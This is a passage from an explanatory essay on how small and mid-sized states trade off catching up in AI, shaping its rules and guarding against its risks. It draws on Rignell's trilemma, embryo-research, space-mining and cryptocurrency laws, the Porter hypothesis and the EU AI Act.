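# Catching up in AI, leading on its rules and guarding against its risks: how small and mid-sized states balance the three

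## The three aims and why they conflict

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many governments elsewhere want policies that strengthen their own AI, give them influence over the rules for AI, and protect against its dangers. These aims can conflict. For example, a strict safety law may protect the public but also lead a promising start-up to move abroad.

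In *AI: The Balancing Act Between Technological Advancement and Global Governance*, a 2023 essay for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, Milo Rignell called the problem a trilemma. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had started a race to catch up with its maker, OpenAI. After leading scientists and company heads publicly warned of a "risk of extinction from AI", a second race began, this one to set the rules. Rignell argued that countries in both races had a further problem, because nobody yet knew how to guarantee or even evaluate the behaviour of the systems they were trying to build.

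The essay compares four countries. China made AI part of its industrial policy in 2015 and aimed to lead the world by 2030. It also regulated early, with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between March 2022 and July 2023. Rignell attributed this mainly to the regime's wish for control at home. The United States had no real plans for binding law and relied on voluntary standards, though five of the nine priorities in its May 2023 strategic plan concerned safety and security. Britain promised light regulation, put £100 million into a task force on safe models and announced a global summit. France's strategy was to close the technical gap. It set aside €40 million for shared models, databases and evaluation tools, and planned an international competition in general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products).

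Rignell thought that the French spending was necessary but "largely defensive", and that the chances of truly catching up with the Americans were slim. Rignell advised France to lead in AI safety instead, by attracting the scientists who wanted to work on safety full time, writing technical standards, and building the tests and audit tools that the coming European AI law would need. France already had engineers who certified aircraft and nuclear plants, a public research programme on trustworthy AI worth over €100 million, and a national testing laboratory with experience of AI.

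Rignell argued that this one policy would serve all three aims. Tests and standards would give France influence over the rules other countries used and would detect dangerous behaviour. They would also help France catch up, because companies would be readier to deploy models they could trust and strict European requirements would disadvantage less reliable foreign systems. Rignell had made the commercial case earlier that year in Institut Montaigne's *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), which called safety Europe's "best differentiation strategy" because the American and Chinese lead was so hard to make up. France later backed a national AI company and hosted a summit, but put less weight on safety than Rignell had wanted.

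### What the aims mean, and who has them

Catching up means narrowing the gap with the leading developers in models, computing power or skilled people. A country can catch up in one of these and fall behind in another. Governance leadership means shaping rules, tests or norms that other states or companies then adopt. Even a good law does not count if nobody abroad follows it. Precaution means acting to limit a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur.

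Some analysts would drop the aim of catching up. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that countries other than the two leaders can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best models to their own governments and economies. Adoption figures give this some support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI adoption at 61% in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. But a country can use foreign models well and control none of them, so high adoption doesn't settle whether it should try to catch up.

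In AI, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no developer of the most capable models but has enough market, skill or diplomatic weight to affect how others use or govern them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for its survey. It covers two of Rignell's four countries, Britain and France.

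Others define middle powers differently. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, means most advanced economies other than the United States and China. That would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which Schwab and colleagues include because both are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Chatham House, a London think tank, counts countries that cannot compete in the AI race but still want to influence it. Diplomats have used the term far longer than AI researchers have, but Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no agreed criteria or list of countries, and notes that Britain and France, as former great powers, might refuse the label. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, describe the concept as losing its application to the real world.

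France and Canada are borderline even on the narrower AI definition, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues settle the matter with the threshold in a Californian law of 2025, which defines a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates put both companies below that threshold. A fixed number seems a poor test over the longer run, since Mistral could cross it one day and still be well behind the leaders. Britain is also borderline, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

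### The size of the gap

Private investment gives a first idea of how far these states are behind the United States. The figures are for 2025 and come from Stanford HAI. The last column shows how many times larger the American total was.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | American total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1 |
| China | 12.4 | 23 |
| Britain | 5.9 | 48 |
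| France | 4.4 | 66 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 67 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 161 |

These sums cover financing rounds for AI companies, so they omit what Google or Microsoft spends from its own revenue. They also understate investment in China, where state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Correcting for these omissions would not improve the middle powers' position. Private investment grew by 160% in a year in the United States and by 7% in Europe, and public money has been far too small to make up the difference. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion in British public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, and $320 million in French ones.

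Computing power, meaning the chips on which companies train and run their models, is even more unevenly distributed. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip (likely range 1.25 to 2.19 million). That was about 17 times as much computing power as two years earlier. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a co-author, 2026) finds that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. South Korea had no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended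 up in the United States and 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else.

States trying to catch up in AI are competing with companies such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly what private investors put into all British and French AI companies in 2025. Anton Leicht has estimated that a group of allied states would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model of their own, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. Leicht does not expect this to happen, according to Reed's summary of a conversation with him. His estimate works out at $125 billion a year, six times what private investors put into AI in all of Europe in 2025. It is one analyst's guess, but the true cost would have to be many times lower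 for a single middle power to afford the project.

### Strict and weak trilemmas

Economists use the word trilemma in a strict sense. A country may want a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital across its borders, and the freedom to set its own interest rates. From work that Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming did in the early 1960s, economists concluded that it can have any two of these and never all three. Investors who can move their money freely will keep moving it until returns match, so that, roughly:

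home interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected yearly fall in the home currency

If everyone expects the exchange rate to stay fixed, the last term is zero, and the home interest rate has to equal the foreign one. If the central bank then cuts its rate, investors sell the home currency to earn more abroad, and the bank has to buy that currency with its foreign reserves to keep the exchange rate fixed. Unless it reverses the cut, its reserves eventually run out. Hong Kong pegs its currency to the dollar and lets capital move freely, so it in effect takes American interest rates. Britain sets its own interest rates and lets the pound float. For many years, China managed its exchange rate and set its own interest rates, which required tight controls on capital.

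An AI trilemma of this kind would need a mechanism as reliable as the investors' trades to undo the third aim whenever a state achieved any two, however rich or clever the state was. A careful state whose rules others followed could then never build strong AI, however much it spent, which is roughly what critics of regulation fear. A state with strong AI and wide influence could never be careful. A state with strong AI and careful rules could never get others to copy those rules, which is hard to believe, since such a state seems the natural one to copy.

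A trilemma also requires that a government can achieve any two of the aims by giving up the third, as it can in the economic case. A middle power that gave up both precaution and influence over the rules might still fail to catch up, given the sums above. It would then be in a worse position than a trilemma, because it would have given up two aims without achieving the third.

*The AI Governance Trilemma (2026)*, a working paper, appeals to the Mundell–Fleming result and makes the strict claim that no jurisdiction can maximise innovation speed, safety and rights protection, and global competitiveness all at once. But it is almost never possible to maximise three different things at once, in any field. The Mundell–Fleming result is much stronger, because it means a country cannot even *have* all three of the policies it covers at the same time.

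On the weaker reading, the aims merely compete for the same scarce resources. Money spent on chips cannot pay for testing. The engineers who can examine a large model for dangers are often the ones who could have built it. Goodwill is also limited, because a government that presses American companies to submit to tests may want to ask the same companies for data centres a month later. A larger budget or a better-designed rule can ease these conflicts, but no budget can ease the conflict in the economists' version. Rignell evidently had the weaker reading in mind, because the essay ends by calling the "unresolvable trilemma" an opportunity. It is therefore worth asking what each country gave up and whether it had to.

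### How each pair of aims pulls apart

Precaution slows developers down, and delay is expensive. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model of data centres, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the site less. The modelled delays come from permits and grid connections, so the figure does not apply to a rule that holds back an AI model for testing, but it may help explain why developers resist any delay. Rignell saw a related danger for Europe. If the law came before adequate tools for testing and compliance, it would stifle innovation without making clear what companies had to do.

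Precaution could also help a country to catch up, if buyers pay more for reliable models. The advice to France depends on this, and the evidence since 2023 is mixed. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of their business, so most buyers did not wait for a certified European product. Yet in nearly every business function, fewer than one in ten had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Doubts about reliability may be part of the reason, but the adoption figures alone cannot show this. Rignell's argument looks weak as a plan for winning the general market and strongest in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where nobody may use a system without proof that it works.

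Catching up can weaken a state's influence over the rules, because the quickest way to get strong AI is to rely on someone who already has it. Leicht's preferred course, as Reed reports it, is for middle powers to join the American-led supply chain and trade data centres or components for access to models. Such a state will hesitate to impose rules that its supplier dislikes. It may also lose standing with other countries, since Patrick argues that a middle power has to look truly independent to be credible, or, in a phrase of the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, to be "nobody's deputy sheriff". Backing a company at home avoids this dependence, but other governments may then suspect that the state promotes rules to favour its own firm, a suspicion that Rignell's remark about disadvantaging foreign systems would do little to ease.

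Technical ability also earns influence. In 2023, as Rignell observed, the American standards institute NIST guided work on AI standards and evaluation, although Europe had the more ambitious law. *Brokerage in the Black Box (2026)* extends the argument to middle powers, arguing that the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises. A third country with enough skill, and with institutions that both sides trust, could therefore mediate between them and certify what each has done. The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that they gain influence by delaying and hedging, aligning with a great power on only some matters, and translating between rival sets of norms. If this is right, a country needs enough expertise to examine a frontier model, which costs far less than building one.

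Governance leadership and precaution conflict because a leader needs others to follow, and fewer will accept a demanding rule than an easy one. Rignell noted that many countries did not want binding regulation, though all of them accepted the need for common standards, and the essay therefore steered France towards voluntary standards. That makes sense if the aim is to have a text adopted, but voluntary standards protect people only as far as companies choose to comply. A government that wants to lead may also need a distinctive message, and a focus on the gravest dangers may not provide one. Britain's November 2023 summit was about AI safety. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) presented the French summit that followed as an opportunity for an "alternative vision", which France had yet to work out.

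Guarding against AI risks can increase a state's influence abroad by improving its reputation. Patrick holds that middle powers have more influence when others trust them to deal with shared problems and contribute to global public goods, and that they lose it when they seem to be after narrow advantage. AI safety work is plausibly such a good, because a test that one government develops for dangerous behaviour can help any other government that has to decide about the same model. Patrick adds that no country's motives are pure and that reputation depends on who is judging. A state can therefore gain influence through precaution even if it acted partly for prestige, provided that other governments find its tests worth using.

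## Rules written to build an industry: embryo research, space mining and cryptocurrency

Rignell's advice to France assumed that a country can gain standing in a technology by regulating it early and well. Three European states had already tried something similar outside AI. Britain passed a law on embryo research in 1990, Luxembourg passed one on space mining in 2017, and Malta passed three in 2018 on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. British scientists accepted a limit backed by criminal law. Luxembourg and Malta mostly gave companies permission, so their experience is weaker evidence on whether caution benefits a country.

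### Britain and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory, was born in Oldham in 1978. IVF gave scientists live human embryos to study, and no country had a law on what they could do with them. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to propose a policy. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) says the committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. The committee's 1984 report proposed that a new authority should license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and that research on an embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime.

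The committee's leading biologist, Anne McLaren, gave the reason for choosing 14 days. At about that point a line called the primitive streak appears on the embryo, an early sign of how the body will be organised. Until then the embryo has no beginnings of a nervous system and can still split into twins, so McLaren thought it was not yet an individual. Warnock also wanted the law to count days. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reports an interview in which she explained that scientists could always argue about whether an embryo had reached a given stage, whereas anyone could count days on a calendar. She later conceded that the number could have been slightly different, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17. Seven of the sixteen committee members dissented on research. Three opposed it altogether, and four opposed creating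 embryos for it.

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes the Warnock committee's limit as a compromise between people with irreconcilable moral views, meant to keep the public's trust in science. The committee was not making industrial policy, and Britain's reputation as a good place to do embryo research was largely a by-product.

Before the law passed, the scientists risked losing their work. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to treat a patient. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, an account of a talk by the fertility specialist Peter Braude, describes how the bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time. The bill would have outlawed two publicly funded research programmes, one of them Braude's. The government's own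 plans, published in 1987, let MPs choose between licensed research and what amounted to a ban. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* reports that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs wanted to give embryos the full rights of a human being.

The scientists' side won partly because it had already shown that regulation could work. After Warnock reported, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary authority that inspected laboratories and issued licences, and researchers kept to the 14-day limit though no law required it. Braude also credits good timing. During the debates, a London hospital announced the first births after genetic testing of embryos, which gave members of parliament an obvious medical reason to let the research continue.

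The 1990 Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Scientists who had an HFEA licence and kept embryos for no more than 14 days could plan years of work without fearing prosecution or a sudden ban. Franklin calls the arrangement strict but permissive, because Parliament allowed controversial research in exchange for very close supervision. The HFEA later approved the extraction of stem cells from embryos, cloning for research, embryos that combined human and animal material, and a technique for preventing some inherited diseases. Franklin cites a comparison by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who concluded that work of this kind went much more smoothly in Britain than in Germany or the United States.

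Other countries copied the limit more readily than the system around it. In 2019, Matthews and Gallego Marquez sorted 21 countries with large research budgets by their rules.

| Rule on embryo research | Countries |
|---|---|
| Legal limit of 14 days or the primitive streak | Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan |
| Legal limit of 7 days | Switzerland |
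| No legal time limit, but usually a 14-day guideline | Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, United States |
| Ban on research | Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey |

An American government report had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, but Congress never made it law, and it became a norm only after Warnock's committee took it up. The countries that adopted it generally did not create a specialised regulator like the HFEA, and some scholars see Italy's ban as a reaction against the British law. Still, eight other legislatures or governments in this group now have much the same limit as Britain, and several more countries have it as guidance. Few middle powers have had that much influence over the rules for any technology.

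It probably helped that the 14-day rule blocked almost no research that scientists could already do. Until 2016, as Cavaliere notes, they could keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days.

#### The law or the science?

Britain's scientific lead came before its law, so the law may have preserved that lead but cannot have created it. Robert Edwards, who later won a Nobel Prize for the work, published the first account of fertilising human eggs in the laboratory in 1969, 21 years before the Act.

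The best evidence on this comes from stem cells. Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries*, calculated each country's share of 1,112 papers published up to 2006 that cited the 1998 article announcing human embryonic stem cells, and compared it with the country's average share of papers citing 50 other prominent biology articles from 1998. Britain had a significantly larger share of the stem-cell papers than of the comparison papers. The United States, which restricted federal funding for the research, had 36% of the stem-cell papers and 46% of the comparison papers. Britain showed no such advantage in RNA interference, an equally new but much less controversial technique, so a general talent for taking up new biology does not explain the result.

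Levine found that the countries that did well usually had long-standing supportive policies, while those that lagged had usually had long, unresolved disputes. This fits the idea that scientists value legal security. But the comparison adjusts only for Britain's general strength in biology, not its particular strength in embryology, which might have produced the same result without any law. A strict statute was not necessary either, since Israel had only guidelines on how long scientists could keep an embryo and still produced 6.5 times its usual share of stem-cell papers. Singapore, which combined permissive rules with generous funding, reached 8.8 times its usual share.

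The Act's main achievement was therefore to protect a lead that Britain already had. This mattered because the Powell vote suggests that the likely alternative was a ban. But AI developers in most countries can train a model without asking anyone's permission, so a licensing law would offer them much less than the Act offered British embryologists in 1990.

#### The limit under pressure

In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and the limit began to stop experiments that were technically possible. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own ban on going past 14 days, as The Hastings Center reports. In 2024 the HFEA recommended changing the law so that researchers could apply, case by case, to go up to a maximum of 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending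 human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended 30 days, with a specific time limit in each project's licence.

Supporters of extending the limit argue that doctors could learn a good deal about miscarriage and birth defects by studying the third and fourth weeks of development. Cavaliere objects that research does not become acceptable just because it is useful and now possible. People who never thought embryo research was right accepted the limit as a compromise, and they might reasonably feel cheated if Parliament extended it as soon as it began to restrict research.

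Scientists can also now grow embryo models, structures made from stem cells that imitate early embryos, and these fall outside the British rules. A limit in days does not suit them, because some models skip stages or develop at an unpredictable pace, as *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* explains. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned that Britain could lose its competitive edge if it did not update the Act. It also warned against treating the models as embryos, because a similar reading of the law had effectively halted the research in Australia.

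Some AI laws, including California's, also rely on a number, imposing extra legal duties on models above a compute threshold. Like the day limit in embryo research, the threshold spares regulators an argument about exactly what they are regulating. It could also fail in a similar way, if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

### Luxembourg and the ownership of asteroids

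Luxembourg's motive was openly commercial. According to Mondaq's *Filling the void*, its economy depended heavily on banking and investment funds, and the government wanted other sources of income. It had successfully diversified before, in the 1980s, by backing SES, Europe's first private satellite operator, which became one of the largest in the world. By 2015 the country's space industry employed nearly 700 people and contributed about 2% of national income, according to PwC Luxembourg's *Luxembourg to conquer outer space with new space resources law*.

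Companies that wanted to mine asteroids and the Moon for metals and water had a legal problem. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but does not make clear whether a company owns what it digs up there. Investors were unlikely to pay for a mission if somebody could dispute who owned the cargo. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own what they mined in space, and in February 2016 Luxembourg announced that it would do the same.

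Parliament passed the law in July 2017 by 55 votes to two. Its first article, in the English text of Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), reads in full: "Space resources are capable of being owned." The second requires anyone exploring for or using them to obtain written authorisation from the ministers in charge and to respect Luxembourg's international obligations. It is debatable whether the law itself complies with those obligations. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, gave a negative opinion on an earlier version, and the government had to amend it, according to The Space Review's *Luxembourg’s law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*.

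Luxembourg competed with the United States by being more open to companies with stakeholders abroad. EBAN, a European investors' network, reported a government spokesman as saying that the American law required most of a company's stakeholders to be in the United States, while Luxembourg did not care where they were. The government also committed €200 million to its space resources programme, and in November 2016 it signed a €25 million investment and cooperation agreement with Planetary Resources, an American start-up that hoped to mine asteroids.

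The first companies arrived before the law. Planetary Resources and another American start-up, Deep Space Industries, had both set up legal entities in Luxembourg by 2016, according to Luxembourg Space Agency's *New space law to provide framework for space*. JD Supra's *Luxembourg sets out to become a global hub* also lists Kleos Space, GomSpace and the Japanese company ispace among those that made agreements with the government. The promise of a law may have attracted some of these companies, but the subsidies may have too, and the evidence here does not separate the two effects.

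Planetary Resources failed within two years of the agreement. De Selding reports in *Planetary Resources debacle threatens Luxembourg’s New Space-friendly policy* that the state had invested at least €12 million and that its refusal to discuss the failure became an issue in the political struggle after the 2018 election. A blockchain company bought the start-up that autumn. Luxembourg gave up its stake of about 10% and later admitted that it had lost the whole investment, according to Behind the Black's *Luxembourg accepts full loss from Planetary Resources investment*. Deep Space Industries also abandoned mining, and another company bought it at the start of 2019.

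The loss was embarrassing but small, at 6% of what the government had committed to the programme. The law cost very little and outlasted the companies. The United Arab Emirates covered space resources in a 2019 law, and Japan passed an act in 2021 that lets companies own what they extract under an approved plan. In 2020 Luxembourg was one of the first eight signatories of the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles under which extracting resources does not in itself count as claiming territory. Luxembourg can take some credit for making the idea respectable outside the United States, but it must share that credit with the Americans, who legislated first and have far more influence in space.

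A property right of this kind is also easy to copy. Once Japan had its own act, ispace no longer needed Luxembourg for legal certainty about ownership. Any advantage Luxembourg keeps will have to come from its engineers, investors and older satellite business. No company has yet mined an asteroid, so nobody knows whether the law will hold up in a dispute over something valuable.

### Malta and cryptocurrency

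In July 2018 Malta's parliament passed three laws on blockchains. One created an authority to certify blockchain systems, and another set out which systems and services it could recognise. The third, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, required cryptocurrency exchanges and other crypto businesses to obtain a licence from the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA). The government promoted the country as "Blockchain Island". Crypto companies in most countries did not know which laws applied to them, and Malta hoped that clear rules would persuade them to move there.

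In March 2018 Binance, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, announced plans to move to Malta, shortly after Japan's regulator had warned it for operating without registration. Prime Minister Joseph Muscat publicly welcomed the company. The press treated Malta as Binance's home for nearly two years, but in February 2020 Malta's regulator, the MFSA, announced that it had not authorised the company and did not supervise it. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

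Malta got the publicity but neither the industry nor the supervision it had advertised. A licensing law gives a state no leverage over a company that never takes out a licence and can serve its customers from elsewhere. The same could happen with AI, since a developer can offer a model over the internet from almost anywhere.

Malta's bet looked better once the European Union had its own rules. Since the end of 2024, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required crypto companies to hold a licence, and a licence from any member state lets a company serve the whole Union. Malta's regulator already had six years' experience and procedures in place. In January 2025, the large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com obtained their licences there.

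The MFSA (2025) points out that Malta's 2018 framework resembled the later EU law. Malta may have influenced the Union, but the likeness could equally come from older European rules on investment services, from which both borrowed heavily. A Maltese licence was valuable because it gave access to the EU market of some 450 million people. The size of that market also gives EU rules influence abroad, because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere (the Brussels effect). Malta, with about half a million inhabitants, could offer nothing comparable in 2018.

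This arrangement also tempts countries to license companies too easily, because the country that grants a licence gets the jobs and fees, while customers across the Union bear the risk if the checks were poor. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor, published a review of how Malta licensed crypto companies. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025), the review found good resources and engagement at the MFSA but weaknesses in how it assessed applications. Sikder (2025), in *ESMA Reviews Malta’s CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight*, reports that the MFSA authorised at least one company with issues still unresolved. The reviewers could not understand why the authority had not used the application to make the company fix its main deficiencies first, according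 to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*.

The MFSA welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations. That is a generous reading, though the review criticised how the MFSA handled applications, not its skill. A regulator has the most power over a company just before it grants a licence, and the MFSA seems to have given up some of that power. Malta's early start brought it business, but the review suggests that it gave up some precaution to get part of that business.

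### Whether strict rules make firms more competitive

Luxembourg and Malta tried to attract companies by making their legal position clear. Rignell hoped, more ambitiously, that strict safety requirements would make European AI companies better than their rivals. This resembles the Porter hypothesis, which the Harvard economist Michael Porter proposed for environmental rules in 1991. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) explains that until then almost all economists had held that making a firm reduce its pollution must also reduce its profits, because the firm would already be using any cleaner method that saved money. Porter replied that managers overlook many such savings. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, and a strict rule can make a firm look for the waste and find a better way of working.

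Economists distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form is that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate more than they otherwise would. The strong form is that this innovation is worth more to the firm than the cost of complying, making the firm more competitive than it would be without the rule. Suppose a rule costs a factory €10 million a year and leads it to invent a process that saves €4 million a year. The weak form holds, but the factory is still €6 million a year worse off. For the strong form to hold, the process would have to save more than €10 million a year.

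The evidence for the weak form is fairly good. A meta-analysis pooling results from 58 papers found that environmental regulation was generally associated with more green innovation. It also found support for Porter's view that flexible rules, which let firms choose how to comply, can foster innovation.

The evidence is weaker for the strong form, which holds that strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The estimates varied widely, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of countries or regions than in studies of firms and industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent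 with the strong form.

That seems too favorable to the hypothesis. If strict rules regularly paid for themselves, significant gains should be more common than they are, especially among the firms that have to comply. The 2,000 estimates also average about 20 per publication, so many must share data and methods and are not independent evidence. But the results don't support the claim that regulation ruins industries either, because significant losses were not the usual finding.

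The strong form of Porter's argument applies to AI safety only if the work a rule requires saves developers money or produces something customers will pay for. Some of that work probably does, such as a test that catches an AI agent deleting the wrong files, a defect that would put buyers off. But few ordinary customers care whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and removing that ability earns the developer little. Porter's argument is therefore more plausible for rules about reliability than for rules against catastrophic misuse, where precaution matters most.

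Regulators would also have to be able to measure the result. An inspector can measure what comes out of a factory chimney and let the engineers decide how to reduce it. Nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model nearly as well, so regulators will be tempted to require particular documents and procedures instead, which leave companies less room to invent something better.

Even a well-designed rule might mainly benefit another country. Environmental laws mostly apply to factories a country already has, whereas a strict AI law in a middle power would apply largely to American companies, and much of the resulting innovation would take place in California. Local firms that test and audit models could still benefit, particularly if other countries later adopted similar rules and needed the same services. Without that foreign demand, a small country would have trained specialists for a very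 small market.

Cohen and Tubb's more favourable results for whole countries may also be of little use here. A country can gain even when individual firms do not, for instance if weaker companies shrink and better ones take over their workers and customers. This takes time and a fair number of companies, so France, with Mistral as its one prominent developer, could not rely on it.

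## The European Union: rules backed by a large market

Most of the European Union's 27 member states are small or mid-sized countries, and they regulate foreign technology companies through the Union. An American AI developer could stop serving Malta with little loss of revenue, but it would be much more reluctant to leave the whole EU market.

In return for this weight, each country gives up some control. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, so no government can pass or block one alone. France lobbied in 2023 to weaken the EU's planned rules for general-purpose AI models and got only part of what it wanted.

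The EU's rules on AI are in the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its supporters hoped that the rest of the world would follow it, as many countries had followed the EU's data protection law.

### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term Brussels effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. Three of them concern the regulator. Its market must be so large that companies will not give it up, and it needs the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. It must also want strict rules, because a company that already meets a stricter standard elsewhere has nothing to change.

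The last two conditions concern what is being regulated. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains that it must be inelastic, meaning that producers cannot easily move their activities out of the regulator's reach. It must also be hard to divide, a condition Bradford called non-divisibility. Making a separate product for Europe has to be so difficult or expensive that a company prefers to apply the European standard everywhere.

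The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, met most of these conditions well. It covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its head office elsewhere. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The United States had no general federal privacy law, so the GDPR was the strictest standard most American companies faced. Enforcement was the weak point, because it fell to national authorities, some of which were short of staff.

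Companies also found it hard to handle Europeans' data separately from everyone else's. To comply, they rebuilt their systems for collecting consent and storing personal data, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker system for other customers. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would extend the law's main rights to its customers worldwide.

Other companies found ways around it. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which put those users outside the law's scope. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers.

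Governments can also spread a rule by copying it, as Brazil did in August 2018 when it passed a data protection law closely modelled on the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call this the de jure Brussels effect, and they call companies' voluntary adoption of a rule the de facto Brussels effect. The two can reinforce each other, since a company that already follows a European rule in its home country may want its local rivals to bear the same cost.

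#### A worked example

The choices that Microsoft, Facebook and the newspapers made follow from a simple comparison of costs. All the figures below are invented. Suppose a developer earns €500 million a year in Europe before paying to comply with a new rule. Complying in Europe costs €60 million, and following the rule in the rest of the world would cost another €40 million. To keep its old product outside Europe, the developer has to pay for a second version.

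| Case (€ million a year) | Cost of following the rule everywhere | Cost of a separate European version | European earnings before compliance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product is hard to divide | 60 + 40 = 100 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 500 | Follow the rule everywhere |
| Product is easy to divide | 60 + 40 = 100 | 60 + 5 = 65 | 500 | Sell a separate version |
| Rule is far stricter | 560 + 40 = 600 | 560 + 90 = 650 | 500 | Leave Europe |

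The developer pays the €60 million whether it sells one version everywhere or makes a separate one for Europe, so that cost doesn't affect whether the rule spreads abroad. The rule spreads if making a second version costs more than following the rule abroad, as it does here (€90 million against €40 million). The developer leaves Europe only if the cheapest way to comply costs more than it earns there.

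The example understates one drawback of strict rules. A stricter rule usually costs more to follow abroad too, for instance because customers there dislike the changes. A rule can therefore lead a company to sell a separate version in Europe even when it is far from strict enough to make the company leave.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2025) describes the Act as a mixture of bans, risk regulation and self-regulation. The Act bans a few practices and imposes heavy obligations on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the drafting, and these rules do not fit the scheme because a single model can be used in many products, some risky and some harmless.

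Providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. According to interface, a European think tank, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirements unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

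The provider of a model that poses a systemic risk has a second set of duties. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the rules can apply to smaller developers, possibly including European ones.

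Engineers usually estimate training computation as follows:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

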